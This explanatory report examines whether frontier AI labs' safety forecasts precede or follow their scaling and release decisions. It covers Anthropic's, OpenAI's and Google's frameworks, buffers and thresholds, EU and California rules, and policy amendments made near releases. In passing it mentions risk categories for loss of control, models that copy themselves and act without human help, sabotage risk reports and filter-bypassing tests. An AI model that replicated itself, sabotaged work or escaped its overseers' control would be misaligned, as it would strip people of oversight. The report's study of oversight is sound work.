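# Forecasts Behind Frontier AI Labs' Scaling and Release Decisions: Made Before the Decision or After It?

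## What does it mean to justify a scaling or release decision with a forecast?

Frontier AI labs are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of these models' abilities are dangerous, such as helping a person make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Since September 2023 the labs have published policies, called safety frameworks, on how they test their strongest models for severe risks and how they will respond to the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a safety framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

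Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are described levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards or a halt once a model reaches them. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the arrangement as a set of "if-then commitments", in which the company promises to take a certain step if a model reaches the level.

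A company has to decide whether to scale or release a model before it knows the facts that matter, so it relies on predictions of them. In principle it would need no forecast, because it would test the model, compare the result with the threshold and act on that comparison.

### The three decisions

A lab can hold back at three points. It can decline to train a larger model, to use a finished model inside the company, or to release it to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) organizes its safeguards similarly, with separate sections for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

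Anthropic gave an example of each in the same month. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing limiting employees' use of a frontier model while testing continued and pausing the general release of new models until the filters against misuse improved.

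The earlier a lab makes a decision, the more it has to rely on prediction. It can test a model before releasing it, but before training one, it can only reason from smaller or older models.

### From test result to decision

Suppose a lab wants to release a model and has a threshold for how much a model can help with biological weapons. The lab first runs a capability evaluation, which tests what the model can do now. Staff might ask the model several hundred laboratory questions, or compare novices who have access to it with novices who do not. Either method gives a result for one version of the model, with one set of tools, on one date.

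The lab must next extrapolate from its test results, because the threshold concerns what people other than the testers could do with the model. An attacker may have more time, better prompts or additional software. OpenAI's framework therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. Methods for getting more out of a finished model also improve after the test. If the lab plans to continue training, it also has to predict how much more capable the model will become before the next test. Labs often measure the interval between tests in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. They leave a margin below the threshold, called a safety buffer.

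Anthropic (2026) acknowledged the limits of this step in an October 2024 entry on the page where it logs changes to its policy. Its first policy had called for a sixfold buffer, but some of its evaluations had not been designed to establish one. The company wrote that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions" and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, and that judgment was itself a forecast. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* (2026), one of its periodic published assessments of the catastrophic risk from its models, lists as one of its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

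Somebody must then judge whether the extrapolated result falls short of the threshold. Test scores can't settle this, because the threshold describes a real-world event, such as a novice building a weapon, that no lab can stage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an older version of Anthropic's policy, under which the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether the company had shown that it was "unlikely to reach" the threshold. This is a judgment about probability, whatever the document is called. Anthropic (2026) has since adopted version 3.4, but the difficulty remains. In February 2026 the company acknowledged that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like".

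Outside reviewers can differ from a lab on whether its models have crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July 2026 models was low, yet found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. A lab can be right about whether a model is likely to cause a catastrophe but wrong about whether it has crossed a threshold, or the reverse.

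Finally, no forecast fully determines the decision. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that two people who accept the same forecasts may still choose differently because they differ in aims, constraints and tolerance for risk. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that companies often leave their risk thresholds, the levels of risk they will tolerate, implicit, so that outsiders can infer them only from what a company does when a model becomes more capable. A lab may also consider marginal risk, the risk its model adds to what other companies' models already impose, which requires a forecast of what rivals will do.

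Sometimes a company says explicitly that it is relying on a prediction. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI research "based on what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed in current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this statement with the technical documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, then the company's newest released model, which Anthropic did not consider to have met the threshold. The two positions are compatible because one is a forecast about a research programme and the other is an evaluation of a single model.

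### Forecasts, targets and evaluations

An evaluation describes what a model did when tested. A forecast is an uncertain prediction about something nobody has yet observed. A target is a result someone intends to achieve. Companies often mix the three in a single sentence.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) separates goal, forecast and evaluation unusually well. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its safety filters by 1 January 2027. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders the company pays to look for them. The company also gave a forecast, saying it had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. In October it evaluated the new system against the outsiders' findings and declared the goal complete.

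A forecast can become a target, and then its coming true is little evidence of anyone's foresight. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace. Chipmakers adopted it as a shared schedule, and Gordon Moore later called it a self-fulfilling prophecy. Sarma and colleagues also see a circularity in AI, where the firms that invest most are often the ones that predict the fastest progress, so neither the spending nor the prediction is independent evidence for the other.

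In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on what developers do, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If he is right, a lab that predicts low risk from its own model is also partly predicting its own conduct, and outsiders need to know how much of the estimate depends on existing safeguards and how much on safeguards the lab intends to build.

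### Gating, planning and after-the-fact forecasts

A gating forecast is a prediction meant to determine whether a company may take a step. For example, a lab's rule might allow a training run to continue only if staff expect the model to stay below a threshold until the next test.

A planning forecast helps a company prepare safeguards in time but does not determine any single step. In August 2026, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might meet the company's highest threshold for cyberattack capability. The company's account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, describes how OpenAI was strengthening its monitoring and security in response.

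An after-the-fact forecast is one that somebody produces or adjusts to support a decision already made. For example, a lab might promise its customers a launch in May. In April, its managers might ask the safety staff for a risk estimate, send back a draft with a high figure, and publish a second draft with a lower one. The lower figure may be correct, but the forecast is still after-the-fact because the managers obtained it to support the launch and would not have let it change their decision.

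One prediction can serve in more than one of these roles. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI said it could not rule out the dangerous capability and was slowing the model down. Eleven days after that statement, OpenAI described the preparations for Astra that the same possibility had prompted.

### Five tests for telling before from after

Motives are hard to observe from outside a company. Procedures leave more of a trail, and five questions can be put to it.

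1. Does the forecast carry a date earlier than the decision? The relevant date is the one on which the company became committed, which may fall well before the formal approval. Contracts for computing power and promises to customers can settle a launch months ahead.

2. Did the company fix the threshold beforehand? If a lab draws its line at a score of 50, the model scores 55, and staff then conclude that real danger begins at 60, the forecast that the model is safe rests on a line drawn around the result.

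3. Would some possible answer have stopped the decision? A written rule that names the stopping answer is good evidence. A past occasion on which an unwelcome answer did stop something is better, and the Astra slowdown is one. Amodei stated a condition of this kind when he said that Anthropic would extend its training delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

4. Did welcome and unwelcome answers get equal scrutiny? Staff who rerun every alarming test and accept every reassuring one will end up reassured, even if each rerun has a sound technical reason.

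5. Did anyone later check the forecast against what happened? By 1 September OpenAI had run further evaluations and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. The earlier warning had been right.

A forecast that catastrophic risk is low is much harder to check. A year without a disaster is likely whether the true annual chance is 1% or 8%, so it is little evidence of how carefully the risk was assessed. Forecasts that name a capability and a date are easier to check, and a lab that publishes only general assurances gives outsiders almost nothing to check.

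Of the five, the date is the easiest to establish and the easiest to satisfy with a forecast that had no influence on the decision. A lab might write in January that its April model will pose "acceptable" risk. The memo predates the release, but nobody has defined "acceptable", the lab has already sold access to the model, staff investigate only the bad results, and no one opens the memo again after April. People who know which decision is coming can write its justification in advance. In a large organisation, five teams might also each file an estimate in January, and managers can then pick the convenient one in April and truthfully say that it came before the decision.

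A forecast that fails some of these tests may still be accurate, but it gives an outsider less reason to change their mind. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much less.

### An illustration with Bayes' rule

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous, and that an assessor either clears a model for release or does not. An independent assessor wrongly clears 10% of the dangerous models and rightly clears 90% of the safe ones. An assessor with an interest in the release clears 80% of the dangerous models and 98% of the safe ones. The chance that a cleared model is dangerous equals the share of all models that are both dangerous and cleared, divided by the share that are cleared at all:

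- Independent assessor: (0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.01 ÷ 0.82, or about 1.2%.
- Interested assessor: (0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.98) = 0.08 ÷ 0.962, or about 8.3%.

An independent assessor and one with a stake in the release may both write, "We judge this model safe to release." If the chance that the model is dangerous was 10% beforehand, the independent assessor's judgment lowers it to about an eighth of that, while the other's barely changes it. A reader who mistakes the second assessor for the first will underestimate the danger by a factor of about seven. If an assessor would clear every model, the chance stays at 10% and the assessment provides no evidence of safety.

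Unlike a clearance, a refusal to clear a model is about equally strong evidence from either assessor. The chance that the model is dangerous rises from 10% to 50% when the independent assessor refuses, and to about 53% when the interested one does. The interested assessor refuses far less often, for about 4% of models against 18%. On these numbers, a lab gives strong evidence when it announces that its own model may be too dangerous, but only weak evidence when it announces that the model is fine.

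The interested assessor may be honest. Motivated forecasting, in which a prediction shifts towards the answer the forecaster or employer wants, can happen without anyone noticing. It can also seem sensible to the assessor, because out of every 1,000 models the interested assessor holds back only 18 safe ones, while the independent assessor holds back 90.

A pass becomes weaker evidence that a model is safe when a team rechecks only the failures. Suppose a team uses the independent assessor's test, reruns it once whenever a model fails, and accepts a pass on either try. If the errors on the two runs are unrelated, the team clears 19% of dangerous models and 99% of safe ones, and the chance that a cleared model is dangerous rises from 1.2% to 2.1%. If the team allows itself about fifteen tries, roughly 80% of dangerous models get through, even though every individual result is genuine.

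## Where do the published safety policies rely on forecasts?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all include forecasts in their safety frameworks. The companies use most of these forecasts to decide when to start preparing, and few can stop scaling or a release on their own. The forecast that can block a release is usually called something else, such as a residual risk assessment, and senior executives generally decide whether it is good enough.

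Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI has two documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, sets out its own approach to the most serious risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union.

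### Alert thresholds

Google calls its main capability thresholds critical capability levels. It sets an alert threshold a little below each one to warn that a model may reach the critical level "in the foreseeable future".

Google needs the warning because it does not run its full assessment continuously. It assesses a new model before the first external release. It assesses a later version only if that version is materially more capable, in a way that could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. In between, a model could pass the critical level unnoticed. The gap between the two lines therefore has to be at least as large as the capability gain that Google expects before it next looks:

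alert threshold ≤ critical level − (expected gain per month × months until the next assessment)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the critical level is a score of 80, that models gain 4 points a month, and that the next assessment is three months away. The alert must then be set at 68 or lower. If progress speeds up to 8 points a month, the alert must drop to 56, because at 68 it would give only six weeks' warning.

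An evaluation triggers the alert, but the level at which it is set depends on a forecast of how fast models will improve. Google accepts this, and allows itself to test more often or adjust the alerts if models improve too fast for the safety buffer. But its framework gives no scores, assumed rate of progress or fixed interval between assessments, so an outsider can't work out how much warning the alerts provide.

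When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. Most plans consist of safeguards. But if Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still "distant" from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold.

Google can have a good reason to change an alarm threshold after a model reaches it, because tests only approximate the real danger and an easy test will set off the alarm too early. Still, the rule allows the company to make that change based on a second forecast, which staff make after seeing the result. A dated public explanation would help outsiders judge whether the threshold was faulty or just inconvenient for the company, but Google does not commit to publishing one.

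OpenAI instead sets "indicative thresholds", test scores that suggest a model may already have reached a dangerous capability. If a model stays below them, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, may conclude that no further action is necessary or ask for a deeper investigation. The margin in these thresholds allows more for errors in the test than for future growth in the model's capabilities.

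In its newer framework, OpenAI adds that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that the model was. Uncertainty then leads to stricter safeguards, but OpenAI does not promise to take this approach every time.

### A threshold that Anthropic can meet by expecting to meet it

Either of two conditions meets Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research. The first is that its models can replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, for which the company must "observe or expect" progress at double the earlier rate.

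Anthropic explains the doubling with an example in which, in a normal year, the company uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute therefore grows ninefold in one normal year and 81-fold (9 × 9) in two. Progress has doubled when the company achieves roughly that 81-fold gain in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, because twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

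This definition relies on several predictions. Anthropic must estimate how fast progress would have been without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe. It must also compare the present rate with the fastest it has recorded without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Even greater acceleration must also seem likely if the trend continues. Steady progress does not qualify, even if it would have slowed sharply without AI tools.

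The words "or expect" matter because the evidence arrives late. Zinner argues that benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is over, so a company that waits for the scores may make its safety decision after the work that decision was supposed to govern.

The other two companies rely more on what has already happened. Google's first threshold in this area applies to a model that the company "has been" using to speed up AI development, with progress already substantially faster than in the past. OpenAI's highest threshold can be met by either what it calls a leading indicator or a lagging one. The leading indicator is a research agent better than any human scientist. The lagging indicator is a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company relying on the lagging indicator might not formally recognise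 an acceleration until months after it began.

Anthropic used its expectation clause in November 2026, when it told investors that it had met the threshold on the basis of future models. Zinner points out that the filing does not identify those models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration. Four days before the filing, Cotra (2026) had argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic and saw only the public findings. If she was right, Anthropic's "expectation" was partly a late recognition of an acceleration that had already begun.

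Outsiders have little evidence to settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, including forecasts of how future models would score. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That is a serious reason, but it means the public can't see the forecast behind the conclusion.

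If the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, keep full logs of its critical AI development work, check its models' behaviour systematically, and test its own safeguards better. It must also get outside review of any risk report with significant redactions. It does not have to stop training or releasing models. Anthropic recommends tougher standards for the whole industry but does not promise to follow them alone, except for some commitments to delay that depend on what competitors are doing.

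Anthropic's expectation is therefore mainly a forecast for planning. This may make the company more willing to forecast honestly, because an unwelcome prediction would require some security work but wouldn't stop a product launch. It also means that the most explicit forecast clause in the three companies' policies offers limited protection if the forecast is alarming.

### Forecasts during development at OpenAI

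OpenAI's older framework mostly covers models that the company is about to release. But if OpenAI's "forecasts and threat models" suggest that a model could pose a severe risk while still in development, the company picks a checkpoint (a version saved partway through development) and applies the framework to that.

Under this clause, forecasts can limit development indirectly. A worrying forecast leads to tests and possible restrictions, while a reassuring one allows development to continue without a covered checkpoint. OpenAI does not specify who makes the forecast, how far ahead it must extend, or how likely the danger has to be. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases about whether the framework covers a model. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but not the forecasts that lead it to decide against applying the framework to an unfinished model.

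Under a second clause, OpenAI will start work on safeguards if a model "appears likely to cross" a capability threshold, before formally deciding that it has. The advisory group also recommends longer-term investments that it forecasts upcoming models will need. These rules are sensible because safeguards can take months to build, and a company that waited for a formal finding would have a finished model without safeguards.

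The strictest clause covers models that OpenAI has "forecasted to reach Critical capability". Critical is the company's top capability level, for dangers with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, one example is a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model forecast to reach Critical requires extra safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

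OpenAI also has a rule to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. The rule is tied to the capability itself, and the policy mentions forecasts only in the passage about extra safeguards, so it is unclear whether a forecast alone would trigger the halt. This matters because if OpenAI waits for the capability to appear, the halt will come after the training run that produced it.

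### Judging the risk that remains

A company can often still release a model that has crossed a threshold if its safeguards are strong enough. The company then has to predict whether those safeguards will hold against people who try to defeat them. This is the prediction that most directly influences releases, and all three companies make the final judgment internally.

At OpenAI, a report covers the ways harm could occur, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the report and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and may reject the recommendation or act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

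Google's assessment may consider how likely misuse is, how likely attackers are to get around the safeguards, and how much the model's capabilities may improve after the assessment. Google can release a model over a threshold externally only after "the appropriate governance function", a body it does not name in the framework, finds the remaining risk acceptable. For models that can speed up AI research, the same requirement covers high-risk uses inside the company but not further development of the model.

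Anthropic puts the judgment in its risk reports. Internal experts draft the report and gather criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They inform the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks, but Anthropic sets no maximum acceptable level of risk. For the threshold on basic chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophic attacks by individuals or small teams significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but declines to guarantee it.

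Publication can also come later than the decision. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months rather than with each new model. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed publicly. If it determines that a model it uses only internally poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Employees may therefore use the model for weeks before outsiders can read why the company thought this was safe.

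Anthropic has the strongest rule for looking back. Each risk report must revisit certain decisions to use models internally since the last report, and discuss whether they still look reasonable given what the company has since learned. It must also disclose important changes in safeguards and any missed goals from the company's safety roadmap. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI called the reports and roadmap valuable for transparency but noted that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

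OpenAI records the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting a risk would no longer hold, and considers every six months whether the safety report on its most capable models needs an update. It can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. Google may revise its assessments after incidents or other new information from use. These reviews can catch outdated judgments. But none of the companies commits to publishing probabilities beforehand and scoring them afterwards, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies' risk forecasts have been accurate.

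Words such as "acceptable" and "sufficiently" also leave open what result would be too risky. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%.

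Almost none of the companies had put a number on the risk they would tolerate, and few had set capability thresholds at which they would pause development. The scores measure what companies had written down, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and Google's version 3.1. Even with the newer texts, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but still give no maximum probability of catastrophe in their policies.

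The table sorts the main clauses by what the prediction does.

| Company | What it predicts | What follows | Kind of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | A model may reach a critical level before the next assessment | A closer assessment and a response plan, which may move the alert | Planning |
| Google | How much risk remains after safeguards | An internal body allows or refuses the release | Gating |
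| Anthropic | AI progress will run at double its earlier rate because of automation | More security, monitoring and outside review | Planning |
| Anthropic | How much catastrophic risk remains, and whether benefits justify it | Two executives decide on development and deployment | Gating, at their discretion |
| OpenAI | An unfinished model could pose a severe risk | The framework covers a checkpoint during development | Gating, indirectly |
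| OpenAI | A model is likely to cross a threshold | Work on safeguards begins | Planning |
| OpenAI | A model will reach the Critical level | Development requires extra safeguards | Gating |
| OpenAI | Safeguards will keep severe harm sufficiently unlikely | Company leaders allow or refuse the release | Gating |
| OpenAI | When the case for accepting a risk would stop holding | A later review may reopen the case | Planning |

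### The timeline that the EU Code requires

The European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, calls for a forecast with a date, which the companies' own policies lack. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

Signatories must divide the most serious risks into tiers, including at least one that their model has not reached. They must also estimate when they "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or on forecasts pooled with other companies. Signatories must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

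A lab whose best model is in the second tier for cyberattacks might estimate a 60% chance of reaching the third tier between March and December 2027, assuming its training compute keeps tripling every year. If a third-tier model arrived in January, outside that range, a regulator could ask which assumption had failed. The estimate is a planning forecast, since the lab would not have to stop just because the date was near.

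Under the Code, a signatory should proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable after adding a safety margin, and that margin must allow for capability gains after the assessment. The decision therefore depends partly on a forecast, although the company chooses the size of the margin.

The companies' public frameworks contain much of this structure but not the dates. OpenAI sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control over a model. It also promises appropriate safety margins, but it does not estimate when it will reach the next tier. Google and Anthropic give no such dates in their frameworks either, and Anthropic deals with legal requirements in separate documents.

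The companies may still have met the requirement. The Code allows them to publish a summary while the EU's AI Office receives the full framework, and OpenAI presents its document as such a summary. The estimates may well exist, but if only a regulator can read them, no one else can compare them with events or see whether they changed as a release approached.

Anthropic gave investors something closer to a public timeline. According to Zinner, it wrote in an amended prospectus on 2 November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated AI research. Eight days later, it announced that it had met the threshold. This is weak evidence of forecasting skill because Anthropic made both the forecast and the finding that confirmed it.

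### What California requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework but does not require a timeline. The framework must explain how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, how they apply safeguards, and how they review both before releasing a model or using it extensively themselves. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

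The law still relies on prediction, because someone in the company has to judge which risks are foreseeable. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers are also forbidden from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt only if it was also reasonable in the circumstances, so an unreasonable forecast is not protected even if the developer sincerely believed it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

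Suppose a lab announces that its new model poses very low risk, and the model later helps someone cause a disaster. The disaster alone would not prove a violation, because unlikely events sometimes happen. Internal estimates from before the announcement would matter much more. If safety staff had estimated a much higher risk and managers had left that estimate out of the announcement, the lab would struggle to show good faith.

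The ban therefore gives companies a reason not to publish forecasts they privately disbelieve. It does less to deter sincere forecasts biased by what a company wants to be true, unless the reasoning behind them is unreasonable. It may also encourage vague forecasts, because "low" is harder to prove false than "below 1% this year".

The law requires companies to follow the framework they publish under it. OpenAI has designated its newer governance framework as that document, but its older framework contains the clauses about models "forecasted" to become Critical and about bringing unfinished models under the rules.

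## Were the rules changed as models approached them?

The companies write their own safety frameworks and can amend them. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, and OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. Several amendments loosened a rule around the time a model came close to it. Others tightened rules, mostly those on disclosure and oversight, which can't stop a training run or a release.

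### The sixfold buffer

No lab has adopted a clearer forecast requirement than the safety buffer in Anthropic's first policy. Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. It aimed for its tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold rise in effective compute short of being dangerous.

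Suppose, with invented units, that a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. The alarm should then go off at 100. In the worst case, a model narrowly passes at 99. The next test comes after a fourfold rise, at 396 units. The alarm goes off, and the model is still short of 600 by a factor of about 1.5:

margin left at the next test = buffer ÷ testing interval = 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5

Training could use up that remaining margin while staff ran the tests. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's later example of normal progress, the full buffer would last about ten months and the remaining margin about two.

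This works only if the buffer really is sixfold. If the alarm goes off when effective compute is only a threefold increase below the danger level, a model that narrowly passes one test will be a third beyond that level by the next. To know the size of the buffer, staff must predict what a model with six times the effective compute could do, and tests of the current model don't measure that.

Anthropic also decided in advance that if a model triggered the test's warning before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause training and investigate. If the test had been too cautious, staff could write a new one, but the company had to amend the policy before resuming training. If the model was close to being dangerous, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. The buffer was therefore a gating forecast. Anthropic also planned to forecast each model's capabilities before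 training it, but only to inform executives and the board.

### From a number to informal estimates

Anthropic dropped the sixfold requirement in October 2024, when it admitted that it could not predict buffers confidently. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), staff would instead give "informal estimates" of how further scaling and research would affect capabilities and test results. Anthropic said it made the change because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

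According to a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the estimates were staff predictions of how far widely available techniques for getting more out of a model might improve, and of how the model would score on the same tasks at the next round of testing. The company hoped to improve these forecasts until it could rely on them for judging risk, which implies that it could not yet do so. It kept the fourfold testing interval, but the size of the buffer was now unknown. An outsider therefore could not tell whether the buffer was more than fourfold, as it had to be to leave any margin at the next test.

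The same update relaxed two other rules. After finishing one round of tests three days late, Anthropic extended the deadline from three months to six, arguing that the shorter one had led to rushed work. It also changed the rule for models that can copy themselves and act without human help. Reaching this threshold had automatically required stronger safeguards, but would now prompt more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had concluded that models at the original level were not dangerous enough to need them.

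One change made the policy stricter by requiring Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold, and to treat the model as over the threshold if it could not. In May 2025 the company could no longer make that case for chemical and biological weapons, so it applied stronger safeguards to its new model, Claude Opus 4. Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the policy's next rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that more than nine months later the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Because the rule put the burden of proof on Anthropic, the company was restrained by being unable to forecast the risk.

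### Amendments and nearby releases

| Date | Amendment | What happened nearby |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic replaces the sixfold buffer with informal estimates | It releases an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet a week later |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic drops a promise to define tests for the next danger level before building models at the current one | It releases Claude Opus 4 less than eight weeks later |
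| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI rewrites its framework | It releases its o3 and o4-mini models the next day |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic narrows its security standard | It releases Claude Opus 4 eight days later |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause | Two weeks earlier, it had struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic redefines its automated-research threshold | Readers had questioned the February wording |
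| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic redefines the same threshold again | A week later comes the cut-off date for the models in its August risk report |

An amendment's content matters more than its date, because labs release models so often that closeness in time is weak evidence by itself. If a company released a major model every ten weeks, an amendment on a random date would have about an 11% chance of falling in the eight days before a release. Rewriting a framework also takes longer than a day, so OpenAI must have prepared its new rules and its new models at the same time.

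The change of 14 May 2025 is hard to attribute to chance, because it lowered a standard that Anthropic was about to apply for the first time. The standard covered protection against theft of model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning anyone who had or could request access to the systems that process the weights. This group included the employees best placed to steal the model.

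Anthropic reasoned that the chemical and biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Those people were more likely to bypass a model's filters than to get a stolen copy, and few employees could steal one anyway. Karnofsky says some colleagues had thought the company was aiming to prevent theft even by technical staff with authorised access, a goal he considers unrealistic for the time they had. Both explanations may be true, but his suggests that the deadline, as well as the danger, limited what the company could promise.

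OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the April rewrite as a sharper focus on risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and into other policies. It placed nuclear and radiological risks in a research category for dangers that did not yet meet its criteria for full tracking. It allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. But it also made the framework stricter by introducing separate reports on how well its safeguards work.

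OpenAI did not announce every loosening of its safety framework. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes in such frameworks, identifies a footnote that OpenAI's twelve-item change log does not mention. Under the footnote, a model that OpenAI makes by fine-tuning, compressing or distilling one below its High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures. The footnote relies on a forecast that the derived model will not be much more dangerous than the original.

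Other labs have made changes with less explanation. According to *Silent Revision*, between February and August 2025 xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, without explaining the change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a company may weaken its public text while keeping its internal practice the same or even improving it. Without a stated reason, outsiders can't tell whether the practice has weakened too, which matters most when the change comes close to a major release.

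### Did version 3.0 break a commitment?

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of models whenever its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed that commitment in February 2026. It also removed the threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, which Anthropic had been struggling to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6. GovAI points out that this also ended Anthropic's promise to explain, once a model crossed that threshold, how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic had just published a report on sabotage risk for Opus 4.6 anyway, so the change saved it little work at the time.

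Anthropic gave three reasons for changing its rules. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could not argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either, and longer studies finished only after stronger models were available. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, no company could implement the most demanding safeguards alone.

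Karnofsky's account reveals more about forecasts. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He believed that under the old policy, this would have forced a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls as a result. Still, a senior insider is describing motivated forecasting as a present danger, caused by the severity of the penalty for crossing a threshold.

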